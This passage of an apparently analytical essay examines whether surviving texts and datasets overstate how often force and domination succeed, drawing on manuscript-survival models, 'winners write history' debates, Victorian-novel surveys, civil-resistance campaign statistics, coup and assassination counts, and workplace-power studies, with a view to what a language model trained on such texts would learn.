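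Translation also helped stories survive. *Saved in translation?* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2026) found that stories in both French and Dutch were less likely to vanish completely, because a story lost in one language could survive in the other.

The ecological method treats a manuscript from 1150 and one from 1440 as equally likely to survive, and it doesn't account for a scribe needing an existing copy to make a new one. In *On the transmission of texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026) therefore simulated both copying and loss, and fitted the simulation to evidence from about 2,000 medieval manuscripts of French chivalric tales. In each period, every manuscript has some chance of being copied and some chance of being lost. After 250 simulated years copying stops, and for another 250 years manuscripts can only be lost.

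Camps and colleagues simulated the copying and loss of manuscripts in three scenarios. With constant rates of copying and loss, 1.4 percent of manuscripts and 42 percent of works survive. If a disaster halfway through the copying period destroys half the manuscripts, the figures are 3.3 and 48 percent. If a work is popular at first and scribes gradually stop copying it, the figures are 4.4 and 66 percent. The ecological formula overestimated the survival of works by up to a factor of two when the team applied it to the simulated survivors.

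Works survived best in the version with early popularity, which suggests that the first years matter a lot, because a work with only a few copies can easily vanish. The team treats this as a hint from one scenario and did not measure it in historical data. But the mathematics of the constant-rate version makes it plausible. In that version, the average manuscript gives rise to 2.3 copies before it is lost. Even so, a work that starts as a single manuscript has about a 1 in 2.3 (43 percent) chance of dying out through bad luck alone while scribes are still copying. If its author can pay for three manuscripts at the start, all three lines have to die out, and the chance falls to 0.43³, or about 8 percent.

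A small early advantage can therefore decide whether a text reaches later readers. A king could easily get that advantage, but so could others. Camps and colleagues mention the abbess Hildegard of Bingen and the writer Christine de Pizan, who both supervised the copying of their own works.

Both research teams studied fiction, and neither sorted the stories by who wins. The survival rates therefore don't directly measure whether texts about successful force outlast texts about failed force. Some of the most famous stories are about defeat, such as the death of Roland in the *Song of Roland* and the fall of Troy.

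### When does loss follow power?

In *Überlieferungs-Chance und Überlieferungs-Zufall* (1985), the German historian Arnold Esch distinguished the chance of transmission from the accident of transmission. The chance of transmission means a document's prospects of surviving, which are better for some kinds of document than others, for reasons a historian can work out. A monastery that lasts for 800 years will look after its title deeds far better than a family of tenant farmers will look after its letters. The accident of transmission is luck, such as a fire that destroys one archive and spares the next, or the box of old papers in which Wald's memoranda survived.

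Accidents can destroy nearly all texts without favoring winners. If fires and damp destroy 95 percent of texts at random, the shares of successes and failures that remain on record both fall to a twentieth of what they were, and the ratio between them stays the same. The enormous losses of medieval manuscripts are therefore not evidence of survivorship bias in favor of force.

Random loss can still mislead someone who counts events instead of texts. Suppose again that one in five attempts to seize a throne succeeds, and that each success leaves fifty texts and each failure five. Before any texts are lost, a historian who counts the recorded attempts finds the correct success rate of 20 percent. Then accidents destroy 95 percent of the texts at random. A success has a 92 percent chance of keeping at least one text, but a failure has only a 23 percent chance, so about half of the attempts the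 historian can still find were successful. The share of texts about successes, which matters more for a language model, is about 71 percent both before and after the losses.

Surviving texts could be skewed if some kinds were more likely to be transmitted than others, and some of these differences do follow wealth. Kestemont and colleagues cite older estimates, based on medieval library catalogs from the Holy Roman Empire, that about 7 percent of ordinary manuscripts survive but about 20 percent of luxury ones. They warn that the catalogs are few, come from well-protected collections and often omit cheaper books. Even if the gap is real, it separates rich owners from poor ones, not necessarily winners from losers, since a duke executed for rebellion may have owned prayer books as luxurious as the king's.

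Who won matters only if victory itself improved a text's chances of survival. It must often have done so, since a successful usurper takes over the royal archive along with the palace. But the winner's side also has to stay in power. In the year Frederick the Great died, his successor began preserving the late king's rooms at Potsdam. Christophe shot himself during an uprising, and the republicans who took over his kingdom let his palace decay. Trouillot points out that Christophe had no political heir who wanted to keep it. A conqueror whose regime collapses soon after his death may leave less behind than a mediocre king with a long line of descendants.

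Esch's distinction also bears on which strategies leave a record. People take the most care of documents that prove a lasting right, such as land grants, treaties, marriage contracts and town charters. Many of these record a bargain, and each party has a reason to keep its own copy, so one fire is less likely to destroy the evidence. Raids and extortion give nobody a right that a court would uphold. On this reasoning, archives should preserve successful bargains better than many successful acts of force. Conquest is a partial exception, because a conqueror who hands out land to his followers creates deeds that their descendants have a reason to keep.

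## Do winners write history, and does it favour domination?

Defeated people wrote some of the most widely read histories, and victors have often written about tyrants who fell. If victors always wrote history, as the saying goes, and always described their own rise to power, the record would contain many successful conquests and almost no failed ones.

People often credit Winston Churchill with the saying that winners write history. In *History from Loss*, a collection about historians who wrote after defeat, in exile or in prison, Hughes-Warrington and Woolf (2023) doubt that he ever said it. He did tell the House of Commons in 1948 that all parties should leave the past to history, "especially as I propose to write that history myself." According to an essay on the history blog The Scholar's Stage, he would never have written his account of the Second World War if British voters had not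 removed his party from power.

### What supports the saying

Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE, after three wars, and no Carthaginian account of those wars survives. Greek writers who traveled with the Carthaginian general Hannibal wrote about his campaigns, but only fragments of their work remain. According to the Roman author Pliny, the Senate gave Carthage's libraries to African kings and kept one work, a treatise on farming, which it ordered scholars to translate.

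Readers therefore know the Carthaginians mainly through their enemies and their enemies' friends. Readers still know that Hannibal lost, because Roman writers described his invasion of Italy at great length. The missing accounts would probably change readers' views of Carthage's motives and government more than their views of its success.

Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic, was more concerned with historians' sympathies than with who wrote the history. In his theses on the philosophy of history, which he wrote in 1940, a few months before he killed himself while fleeing the Nazis, he criticized historians who tried to relive a past age by forgetting everything that came after it. He argued that such historians inevitably sympathize with the victor. He also argued that today's rulers are the heirs of earlier conquerors, and that they inherited the treasures historians admire as spoils.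 If he was right, a scholar born centuries after a war, with nothing to gain from it, may still take the winner's side.

Public monuments fit this view. Hughes-Warrington and Woolf cite a count of the monuments listed on the Monument Australia website. About 190 of just over 34,000, or roughly half of one percent, acknowledge Aboriginal history.

### Historians who lost

The Athenian general Thucydides arrived too late to save the city of Amphipolis from the Spartans in 424 BCE. Athens exiled him for twenty years, and he wrote the history of the war between Athens and Sparta, which Athens lost. In *The Falsest of Truisms*, the military historian Richard DiNardo points out that all the other surviving voices from the war are Athenian too, because the Spartans had little interest in literature.

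Sima Qian, court astronomer to Emperor Wu of China, defended a general who had surrendered to the enemy. The court convicted him of trying to delude the emperor and sentenced him to castration. A self-respecting man was expected to kill himself first, but Sima Qian accepted the punishment so that he could finish his history. Later generations know Emperor Wu largely as Sima Qian portrayed him.

Josephus commanded Jewish forces in the revolt against Rome that began in 66 CE. He surrendered, moved to Rome and wrote the history of the revolt with the support of the emperors who had crushed it.

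The essay on The Scholar's Stage suggests that defeat gives able people time and a reason to write. It adds that these historians usually come from a defeated elite, who could have held power and still have an education and contacts. Colonel Sans Souci had no such advantages, and Trouillot had to piece together his story from other people's papers.

DiNardo gives a similar explanation for the books about the American Civil War. Northern generals had other things to do after 1865, and few wrote memoirs, although Grant, Sherman and Sheridan did. Most of the surviving Confederate leaders wrote one. Former Confederate officers also founded the Southern Historical Society, which began publishing its papers in 1876. Two of them, Jubal Early and William Pendleton, used the society to portray Robert E. Lee as a saint and to blame the defeat on James Longstreet, a general who had criticized Lee in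 print.

These writings helped create the myth of the "Lost Cause", in which the South fought nobly for its rights and slavery had little to do with the war. The myth shaped popular histories for generations, and later films such as *Gone with the Wind*. DiNardo observes that people still usually think of Gettysburg as Lee's defeat rather than George Meade's victory.

The Confederates lost the war, but by 1877 white southerners who opposed equal rights, many of them former Confederates, had regained control of the southern state governments, partly by terrorizing black voters. The Lost Cause was the losing side's account of the war, but it also justified the rule of the people who governed the South afterward. An author's defeat is therefore not evidence that he opposed domination.

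### Does defeat bring insight or excuses?

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued in a 1988 essay that victors may make history in the short run, but that in the long run the gains in understanding it come from the defeated. Victors got what they wanted, so they easily come to see their success as the natural result of a long development. The defeated have to explain why things didn't turn out as they had planned or hoped. They may look for slower and deeper causes, and the explanations they find can stay useful long after the war that prompted them.

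He offered this as a hypothesis, and his evidence has its own survivorship problem. Two of his examples, Thucydides and Machiavelli, are historians people still read. Defeated writers who explained nothing have mostly been forgotten, so the famous ones can't show that defeat usually makes people wiser.

Germans made excuses for their defeats in both world wars. After the first, many believed that Jews and communists had stabbed the army in the back, and the Nazis built much of their propaganda on this. After the second, as DiNardo recounts, captured German generals wrote studies for the US Army, supervised by Franz Halder, a former chief of the German General Staff. In these and in their memoirs, they blamed the military failures on Hitler and the crimes on Heinrich Himmler, both of whom were dead. Secret recordings made in captivity show that they had said the opposite in private.

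Such books record a failure but leave the strategy looking sound. A reader of the generals' memoirs would learn that Germany lost the war but might have won it under better command. Even Thucydides can be read this way. He praises the Athenian leader Pericles for predicting that Athens would prevail if it did not try to enlarge its empire during the war, and contrasts this with his successors' recklessness. Emily Greenwood argues in her chapter of *History from Loss* that stories of exemplary failure are compatible with a will to dominate, because an ambitious reader can study them to avoid the same mistakes. Some 500 years after Thucydides, the Greek orator Dio Chrysostom recommended historians to statesmen partly for this purpose.

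Adding accounts of failed conquests to a corpus might therefore lower a model's estimate of how often conquest succeeds without making conquest look like a bad idea. The effect depends on whether writers blame the attempt itself or the people who carried it out.

### Who wrote, whose side they took and what happened

Hughes-Warrington and Woolf describe their book as a challenge to the saying but don't call it a refutation. They grant that victors' history dominates popular views of the past. They object to the word "always" and to the idea that every history belongs to one side or the other. Jawaharlal Nehru wrote his *Glimpses of World History* in a British prison and later became India's first prime minister. The Persian historian Atâ-Malek Joveyni willingly wrote the history of the Mongols, who had conquered his country.

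The editors' thirty chapters and DiNardo's examples from four wars disprove the claim that winners always write history. But the editors and DiNardo chose these cases because they came from the losing side, so neither work can show how common such histories are.

The saying also conflates who wrote a text, whose side the writer took, and whether the attempt in the text succeeded. These can vary independently. Aeschylus fought for Athens against the Persians, but his tragedy about their failed invasion, staged in 472 BCE, is set at the Persian court and shows the losers' grief.

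| Text | Who wrote it | Whose side the author mostly took | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thucydides on the invasion of Sicily | A general whom Athens had exiled | Athens, with much criticism | The Athenian invasion failed |
| Josephus on the revolt in Judea | A defeated commander living in Rome | Rome | Rome reconquered Judea |
| Joveyni on the Mongols | A Persian in Mongol service | The Mongols | The conquest succeeded |
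| Sima Qian on Emperor Wu | An official whom the emperor had punished | The emperor's critics | The emperor ruled until he died |
| Confederate memoirs | Defeated officers | The Confederacy | Secession failed |
| Aeschylus on the Persian invasion | A veteran of the winning side | Athens, with pity for the Persians | The Persian invasion failed |

Four of the six texts or groups of texts come from people who had lost a war or a political struggle. Of those four, two describe force that worked and two describe force that didn't, so a reader can't infer much about the outcomes in a book from knowing that its author lost.

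The outcomes described in training texts affect a language model's beliefs about how often force works, while the writers' sympathies have more effect on what it might come to value. Bitter books about successful tyrants could teach a model that tyranny works and is hateful. It could also learn from admiring books about doomed rebels that rebellion fails and is admirable.

The amount of text given to victories and defeats also matters. In 416 BCE Athens besieged the small island of Melos, killed the men it captured and enslaved the women and children. Thucydides covers this victory in the last part of one of the eight books of his history. He gives two whole books to the invasion of Sicily, a larger event in which Athens lost its fleet and its army.

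### Chronicles, scripture and tragedy

A chronicle that goes from one reign to the next tends to leave out failed plots, because the plotters most likely to be recorded are those who became king. The biblical books of Kings name nineteen kings of the northern kingdom of Israel, seven of whom took the throne by killing the previous king. Every usurper on this list succeeded because the list includes only people who became king.

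All seven usurpers took the throne, but only three kept it until a natural death. Of the other four, two were murdered by the usurpers who replaced them, one burned the palace down around himself after seven days as king, and one was imprisoned by the Assyrians. The writers also condemn nearly all seven as wicked. Someone who learned about usurpation from these books could find support in the text for concluding either that it is easy or that it ends badly.

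Scripture contains many other rulers who come to a bad end, such as the Pharaoh whose army drowns in the Red Sea. It also contains Joshua's conquest of Canaan, which succeeds with God's approval. In stories like these, whether force succeeds tends to depend on whether it is righteous.

Victors have reasons to tell stories about fallen tyrants. Shakespeare wrote *Richard III* under Queen Elizabeth I, whose grandfather had taken the crown from Richard in battle. The play suits her family because it presents Richard as a murderous usurper who loses everything and her grandfather, also a usurper, as a liberator. The Roman emperor Augustus, who won his position in civil wars, began the official account of his achievements by claiming that he had raised an army to free the republic from a faction. Winners' history can therefore contain many successful uses of force under other names, such as liberation,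 while the people it calls tyrants mostly fail.

Tragedies about hubris, or arrogant overreach, also end with the fall of the powerful, but the ending is only a small part of the text. Macbeth murders his king in the second act and holds the throne until the fifth. Suppose a villain in a novel threatens ten people. Nine give in and the tenth goes to the police, so the villain fails even though nine of the ten threats worked. A model trained on the novel is trained on all ten scenes, and the ending may not outweigh the nine in which the threats worked.

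### What villains want in Victorian novels

Johnson, Carroll, Gottschall and Kruger ran a survey about characters in British novels of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and first reported on it in 2008. *Graphing Jane Austen* (Carroll, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the researchers invited scholars and students of Victorian literature to pick characters from a list and answer questions about them online. About 519 people filled in 1,470 questionnaires on 435 characters from more than 130 novels.

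The respondents said whether each character was a protagonist, an antagonist or an associate of either. They also rated how much each of twelve motives mattered to the character, what the character's personality was like, and how they themselves felt about the character. When several people had chosen the same character, the researchers averaged their ratings. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose scores rise and fall together. The desires for wealth, power and prestige formed one group, which the researchers called "social dominance". Another, "constructive effort", combined learning and creating things with making friends and helping people outside the family.

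The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with 0 as the average for all characters.

| Characters | Social dominance | Constructive effort | Agreeableness | Readers' dislike | Readers' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male protagonists | −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.25 | −0.37 | −0.15 |
| Female protagonists | −0.26 | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.47 | 0.36 |
| Male antagonists | 0.87 | −0.64 | −1.13 | 1.38 | 0.12 |
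| Female antagonists | 0.97 | −0.50 | −1.19 | 1.21 | 0.25 |

Antagonists of both sexes scored about one standard deviation higher than protagonists on social dominance, and far lower on agreeableness. The researchers conclude that the novels set communities of cooperative people against individuals who want to dominate them. They compare this with hunter-gatherer bands, whose members unite to restrain anyone who tries to take charge, and suggest that reading such novels strengthens the same resistance to domination.

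Some of the gap may come from the labels. A reader is likely to call a character an antagonist for bullying everyone, so antagonists would score high on dominance almost by definition. The measure is also broader than domination. A woman in a Jane Austen novel who wants to marry a rich man with a title would score high on it without threatening anybody.

These scores describe what villains want. The survey asked separately how often they get it. Victorian readers expected villains to fail. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest* (1895), a governess describes the novel she once wrote: "The good ended happily, and the bad unhappily. That is what Fiction means."

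Two further results complicate the idea that these novels teach readers to dislike power. Male protagonists scored below average on how much they interested readers, and lower than the villains. Carroll and colleagues think men who do not seek power are less fascinating. In Austen's novels, every heroine ends up with a secure place in the leisure class. Characters who push for rank at others' expense are portrayed unfavourably, but rank itself remains desirable and the class that holds it keeps its position.

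Carroll, Gottschall and colleagues (2012), in a book-length account of the survey, say they expect the same conflict between heroes and villains to appear in at least some stories from most cultures, but that their data support conclusions only about these novels. In many modern thrillers the hero wins by force, so the villain's defeat is also a success for violence.

### Advice on getting power

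Advice books seem the most likely place to find the lesson that domination works, since their writers can choose whichever examples suit them, as Denrell found with business books. But the most famous one, Machiavelli's *The Prince*, is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Machiavelli wrote it after the Medici had returned to power in Florence and had him imprisoned and tortured. He advises a ruler who cannot be both loved and feared to choose fear. Yet Cesare Borgia, whom he holds up as a model, lost nearly everything soon after his father, the pope, died. Machiavelli blames this mostly on bad luck. He also warns that many people have conspired against princes and few have succeeded, a base rate that a collection of success stories would leave out.

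Robert Greene's bestseller *The 48 Laws of Power* (1998) illustrates many of its rules with one story of someone who broke the rule and suffered and another of someone who followed it and prospered. The book therefore includes many failures, but it mostly leaves out people who followed a rule and failed, or broke it and did well. If a rule made no difference and half of people succeeded whether they followed it or not, an author who told only the stories that fit would still show every follower succeeding and everyone else failing. Counting the failures in a text would not reveal this bias.

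Some advice books promote cooperation. Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* (1936) tells readers to avoid criticism, show appreciation and take an interest in others, and supports this advice with many success stories. If such books leave out the people the advice didn't help, they exaggerate the benefits of cooperation too.

### Violence in the news

News could skew the record in the opposite direction from chronicles, toward violent failures. Reporters look for events that are sudden, dramatic and harmful, and these are often all three. In July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government. The attempt collapsed within a day, but it left more than 200 people dead and led to years of arrests and trials for newspapers to report. If a general instead persuades a president to resign in a private meeting, newspapers may report much less about how he did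 it.

A successful coup also changes what reporters write about. The colonel who took power appears in the news for years as president, opening bridges and meeting foreign leaders, and most of those articles do not mention how he got the job. A model might read far more about him than about a failed plotter without reading more about his coup than about the failed one.

It is easier to work out how often candidates win elections than how often coups succeed. Newspapers commonly print the votes for every candidate, including the losers, and election officials have the list of names before anyone votes. No such list exists for coups. News may therefore give a fairly accurate picture of elections, while its picture of force includes too many spectacular failures and too few quiet successes.

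### Which way would the whole record lean?

Different kinds of writing seem to portray domination differently. Chronicles organized by reign favour people who gained power, novels and tragedies tend to punish villains, and news covers violence that went wrong. Whether a corpus favours domination overall would depend on how much of each it contains.

Suppose that force succeeds in 40 percent of real attempts, 70 percent of those in chronicles, and 10 percent of those in novels. (These figures are invented.) If a corpus contains equal numbers of attempts from chronicles and novels, the combined rate is 40 percent, which happens to be correct. The rate is 55 percent if three quarters come from chronicles and 25 percent if three quarters come from novels. Even when the average is correct, each genre is off by 30 percentage points, and a model that can tell a chronicle from a novel might repeat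 the error of whichever one it is continuing.

Measuring whether training text favours domination would require a random sample of passages. For each attempt to gain power, coders would record the method, the outcome and whether the account is fact or fiction. They would also have to agree on when to judge the outcome, because Napoleon's seizure of power would count as a success in a history of France that ends in 1810 but might not in one that continues to 1815.

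## How often do force and domination succeed?

A model overrates force only if it predicts that force will succeed more often than force actually does. Checking this requires a list of attempts that includes the failures. Researchers have compiled such lists for uprisings, coups and attempts to kill rulers, but nobody has one for private threats.

According to Nicholasen, in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth had studied terrorism, civil wars and the French, American, Russian and Algerian revolutions, and suspected that only force had ever brought major political change. All four revolutions succeeded, so they were a poor guide to how often revolutions fail. A workshop then challenged Chenoweth to prove that violence worked better than nonviolent resistance. Because nobody had compared the two systematically, Chenoweth and a colleague, Maria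 Stephan, did so themselves.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each was a series of organized actions, nearly always aimed at ending a government, driving out an occupying army or forming a separate state. They left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement. They classed a campaign as violent if it used significant violence, and as successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They put partial gains, such as limited autonomy, in a separate category and counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures.

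By these rules, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. Stephan and Chenoweth also cite a finding by the political scientist Max Abrahms that terrorist groups achieved their policy goals only 7 percent of the time.

"Why Civil Resistance Works" attributes the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to the number of people who take part. Many people who would never join a guerrilla army will join a strike or a boycott, and a government that attacks unarmed crowds may turn its own supporters against it. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as the violent ones. The data did not support every part of the explanation, since nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely to make soldiers and police disobey orders on a large scale.

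Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns through 2019, of which 565 had ended. The success rates barely changed, at 51 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent for violent ones. About 61 percent of the violent campaigns failed without even a partial gain, compared with 33 percent of the nonviolent ones.

A model that predicted that armed uprisings would usually win would therefore be badly wrong. But governments also use force against the rebels, and when the rebels lose, that force has usually worked. The same figures therefore suggest that force works much better for people who already hold power than for people trying to take it.

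### The decline since 2010

Both kinds of campaign have done worse since 2010. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones succeeded in the following decade. The nonviolent rate had peaked at 65 percent in the 1990s. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) gives a more recent count of 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, or 46 percent. That period includes both the 1990s peak and the decline after 2010.

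| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% | Stephan and Chenoweth |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% | Chenoweth |
| 1990–2020 | 46% | not counted | Chenoweth and Cebul |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% | Chenoweth |

Recent protests led by young people have had mixed results. Crowds brought down governments in Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, but Moroccan security forces arrested thousands of protesters, and a crackdown in Tanzania in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people.

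Chenoweth blames the decline mostly on the movements. In the 1990s the average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, but since 2010 the average has been 1.3 percent. Movements have also come to rely on street demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than a general strike does. Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026), who train and support activists, put more weight on governments. They argue in *Does nonviolent action still work?* that authoritarian governments have adapted to new conditions faster than the movements have.

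The period in which mass movements for democracy succeeded may have been unusual. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether these movements made a democratic transition more likely at different times between 1900 and 2019. They found a clear effect only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. To check whether a few famous cases explained the recent decline, they recoded randomly chosen failures after 2010 as democratic transitions. The decline became much weaker only after they had recoded about ten. They found no link between violent campaigns and democratic transitions in any period.

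Someone who learned about protest mainly from books written around 2000 would therefore overestimate its chances of success today. This could happen even if the books described their own time accurately and left out no failures.

### Do hopeless causes turn violent?

People may take up arms mostly when their cause is already hopeless, so the gap between the two success rates does not prove that violence makes a movement less likely to win.

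Suppose 100 movements face weak governments and 100 face strong ones. Whatever methods they use, movements win 60 percent of the time against weak governments and 15 percent of the time against strong ones. Suppose also that 80 of the movements facing weak governments choose nonviolence, but only 20 of those facing strong ones do. The nonviolent movements then win 48 times against weak governments and 3 times against strong ones, or 51 percent of the time. The violent movements win 12 times against each, or 24 percent of the time. These rates are very close to the real ones, even though the choice of method has no effect on success in this example.

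Chenoweth answers that nonviolent campaigns do not mainly arise against weak or squeamish governments, and that they still succeed more often than violent ones when the analysis controls for the type of government, its repression and its military strength. Observers also tend to call a regime weak only after it has fallen. For example, they thought Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan was secure until a popular uprising brought him down in 2019.

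*Civil Resistance and the 3.5% Rule*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further reply. Activists do not know in advance whether the government will crack down, and people in the same movement often disagree about methods, so some choose violence and others nonviolence under the same conditions. The research also found no structural factor, including repression, that systematically predicted whether activists chose violence or nonviolence.

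But the advantage could come from the movement rather than its opponent. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone?* that groups choose the method that suits them. A movement with broad urban support can fill squares and shut down factories. A small ethnic group in a border region can do neither, but it may be able to hold the hills with rifles. Controlling for the army's strength does not remove this difference between movements.

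Both sides accept that large movements win more often. They disagree about whether nonviolence makes a movement large or movements that can expect a large following choose nonviolence. Both could be true, and the two effects are hard to separate in the campaign data because nobody can assign movements to methods at random.

The dispute matters more for choosing between the two methods than for judging whether a model overrates force. If armed uprisings succeed about a quarter of the time, a model that predicts success for half of them is wrong, regardless of why they fail.

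### Which campaigns are missing?

Stephan and Chenoweth meant their campaign data to include failures, but they still had to find those failures in written sources. They took their first list of nonviolent campaigns from the scholarly literature, checked it against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts which conflicts they had missed. They could not include campaigns that governments crushed early on, and they call this the study's major limitation.

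The earlier formula for recorded odds gives a rough estimate of how many failed nonviolent campaigns would have to be missing. Of every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the original data, 53 succeeded. For the true success rate to be only 26 percent, those 53 successes would have to come from about 204 campaigns. The researchers would have had to miss about 104 failures for every 100 campaigns they found, without missing any violent failures. That would be a very large omission, though a government that arrests organizers before their first march may leave no record for historians to find.

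They almost certainly missed violent failures too. Most of their violent campaigns came from a database of wars that requires at least 1,000 battle deaths, so an armed group that the police broke up in its first week would not appear. If failures like these are common, fewer than 26 percent of armed uprisings succeed. The threshold also excludes quick and nearly bloodless successes, and leaving those out would make the 26 percent figure too low.

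Dworschak (2023), in *Replicating and assessing evidence on nonviolent effectiveness*, reproduced the original result, then used simulations to show that it was highly sensitive to overlooked cases and to which other factors the analysis included. He compares the problem to searching only under a streetlight, where it is easy to see. Some other researchers who reran the statistics doubt that they show a clear advantage for nonviolence.

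Better records could also explain part of the decline since 2010. Chenoweth notes that the internet makes it easier to learn about events that would once have gone unreported. A small protest movement that failed in 1965 might have left only a few lines in a local newspaper. If researchers now find more of the failures, the measured success rate will fall even if movements succeed as often as before. Better records could also explain why the average campaign has become smaller relative to the population, but only if the newly visible movements are the smaller ones, which seems quite likely.

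### Coups and murdered rulers

A threshold of 1,000 deaths leaves out quick successes, including coups, which have succeeded at a much higher rate than armed uprisings. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts, of which 227, or just under half, succeeded. They counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

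Their list includes only open attempts. A plot that the security services uncover the night before does not count, although the plotters failed. If there had been one such plot for every open attempt, counting them would lower the success rate to about 25 percent. Nobody knows how many such plots there were, partly because governments also invent plots to justify arresting their rivals.

People who attempt coups are also unusual in that they tend to be soldiers who command troops. Naunihal Singh shows in *Seizing Power* (2014) that attempts by the most senior officers succeed far more often than those by the lower ranks. The success rate of one half for coups therefore does not apply to people without troops who might want to overthrow a government.

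Most attempts to assassinate national leaders fail. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken counted 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004. The leader died in 59 of them, about one in five.

Older data record how rulers died but not how often people tried to kill them. Joseph Saleh found in 2019 that 43 of the 69 Roman emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, or 62 percent, died violently. Violent death was less common among later European monarchs. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 of them who ruled between 600 and 1800. About 22 percent of their deaths were violent, including the roughly 15 percent that were murders.

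These figures can support opposite conclusions about force, because every murder of an emperor counts as a failure for the ruler and a success for his killer. In 193 the imperial guard murdered the emperor Pertinax 87 days into his reign and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who lasted 66 days. Septimius Severus then marched on Rome, took power and defeated two rival generals. He ruled until he died of illness in 211. Of the five men who claimed the throne in 193, he was the only one who did not die violently, and most lists of emperors leave out the two generals he defeated.

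Open seizures of power have become less common. Gleditsch and colleagues show that irregular removals, such as coups, fell from about a third of all leaders' exits in the 1970s to a low of less than a tenth after the 1990s. Some of the force may have become less visible. For example, the officers who took control in Zimbabwe in 2017 insisted it was not a coup, but they pressed Robert Mugabe to resign and offered him a safe retirement if he did.

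### When does an attempt count as a success?

The same uprising can be a success or a failure depending on when someone judges it. Egyptian protesters achieved their demand in early 2011 when they forced Hosni Mubarak from power, but in 2013 the army removed the elected president who had followed him. A researcher who judged the uprising after one year would record a victory for peaceful protest, but after three years would find the army in charge. The campaign researchers have changed their own cutoff for success from two years after a campaign's end, in the original study, to one year after its peak, in Chenoweth's later article.

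How often mass movements succeed depends on their goal as well as the period. Dahl and colleagues found that for most of the twentieth century mass movements made an autocrat more likely to lose office, but they seldom led to democracy before the 1980s. Iran's 1979 revolution, for example, removed the Shah but replaced him with another authoritarian government. By about 2010, mass movements no longer made autocrats more likely to lose office.

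Different goals may also explain why two figures linked to Chenoweth differ so much. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth helps run at Harvard, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. Chenoweth's article reports a success rate of up to 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns in the same decade. A movement that removed a dictator but did not get democracy could count as a defeat in the first figure and a success in the second.

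In a longer essay, Race Maksimovic and Raqib argue for a more generous standard, because judging a movement by whether one leader falls in one round of protest hides real gains. For example, a failed strike may leave behind a union that wins the next one. But the same standard would have to apply to armed groups, which may also lose a war and come back stronger.

Whether force counts as successful can also depend on whether success is measured for a person or an organization. Ne Win ruled Burma for decades while armed rebellions went on in the border regions, and gave up his post in 1988 in the face of a largely nonviolent uprising. That was a failure for him and a striking success for protest. But soldiers killed hundreds of protesters, perhaps thousands, and in September of that year the army took direct control of the country, so force worked for the army as an institution.

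Sometimes two groups succeed at once. In Madagascar in 2025, young protesters demanded better water and electricity supplies and the removal of the president. A military coup removed him, and the soldiers formed the new government. Chenoweth and Cebul think it is unclear whether the protesters will resist the new rulers if those rulers restore water and electricity. A dataset would need a rule for whether to credit the president's removal to the protesters, the army or both.

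### Intimidation as a route to rank

Most people who seek power do so in offices, clubs and councils, without military force. Psychologists who study such groups distinguish dominance, or gaining rank by frightening people, from prestige, or gaining rank because others value your skills and choose to defer to you.

There is good evidence that intimidation and respect can both bring influence. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Joey Cheng and colleagues put students who were strangers into small groups and asked each group to agree on which supplies would be most useful after a crash landing on the Moon. Students whom the others found intimidating had more influence on the group's answer, and so did students whom the others respected. Group members tended to like the respected students but not the intimidating ones. But the experiment covered a single short task, and the students had little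 reason to resist someone they might never meet again.

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, followed people for much longer. They used personality tests that students at American universities had taken before starting their careers. About 14 years later, they asked 457 of the former students how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in the organization.

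Disagreeable students had gained no more power than agreeable ones. Each extra standard deviation of disagreeableness went with only 0.05 standard deviations more power, a difference that could easily be chance. Each extra standard deviation of extraversion went with 0.25 more. Disagreeable people did no better in organizations with a combative culture, and moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable ones.

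The researchers then repeated the study with 214 new participants and also asked 540 of their coworkers how the participants behaved. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Behavior at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Helping and caring about others | 0.36 | −0.23 |
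| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less helpful, which was associated with having less power. The two effects roughly canceled out. Extraverts did somewhat more of everything in the table, including intimidation.

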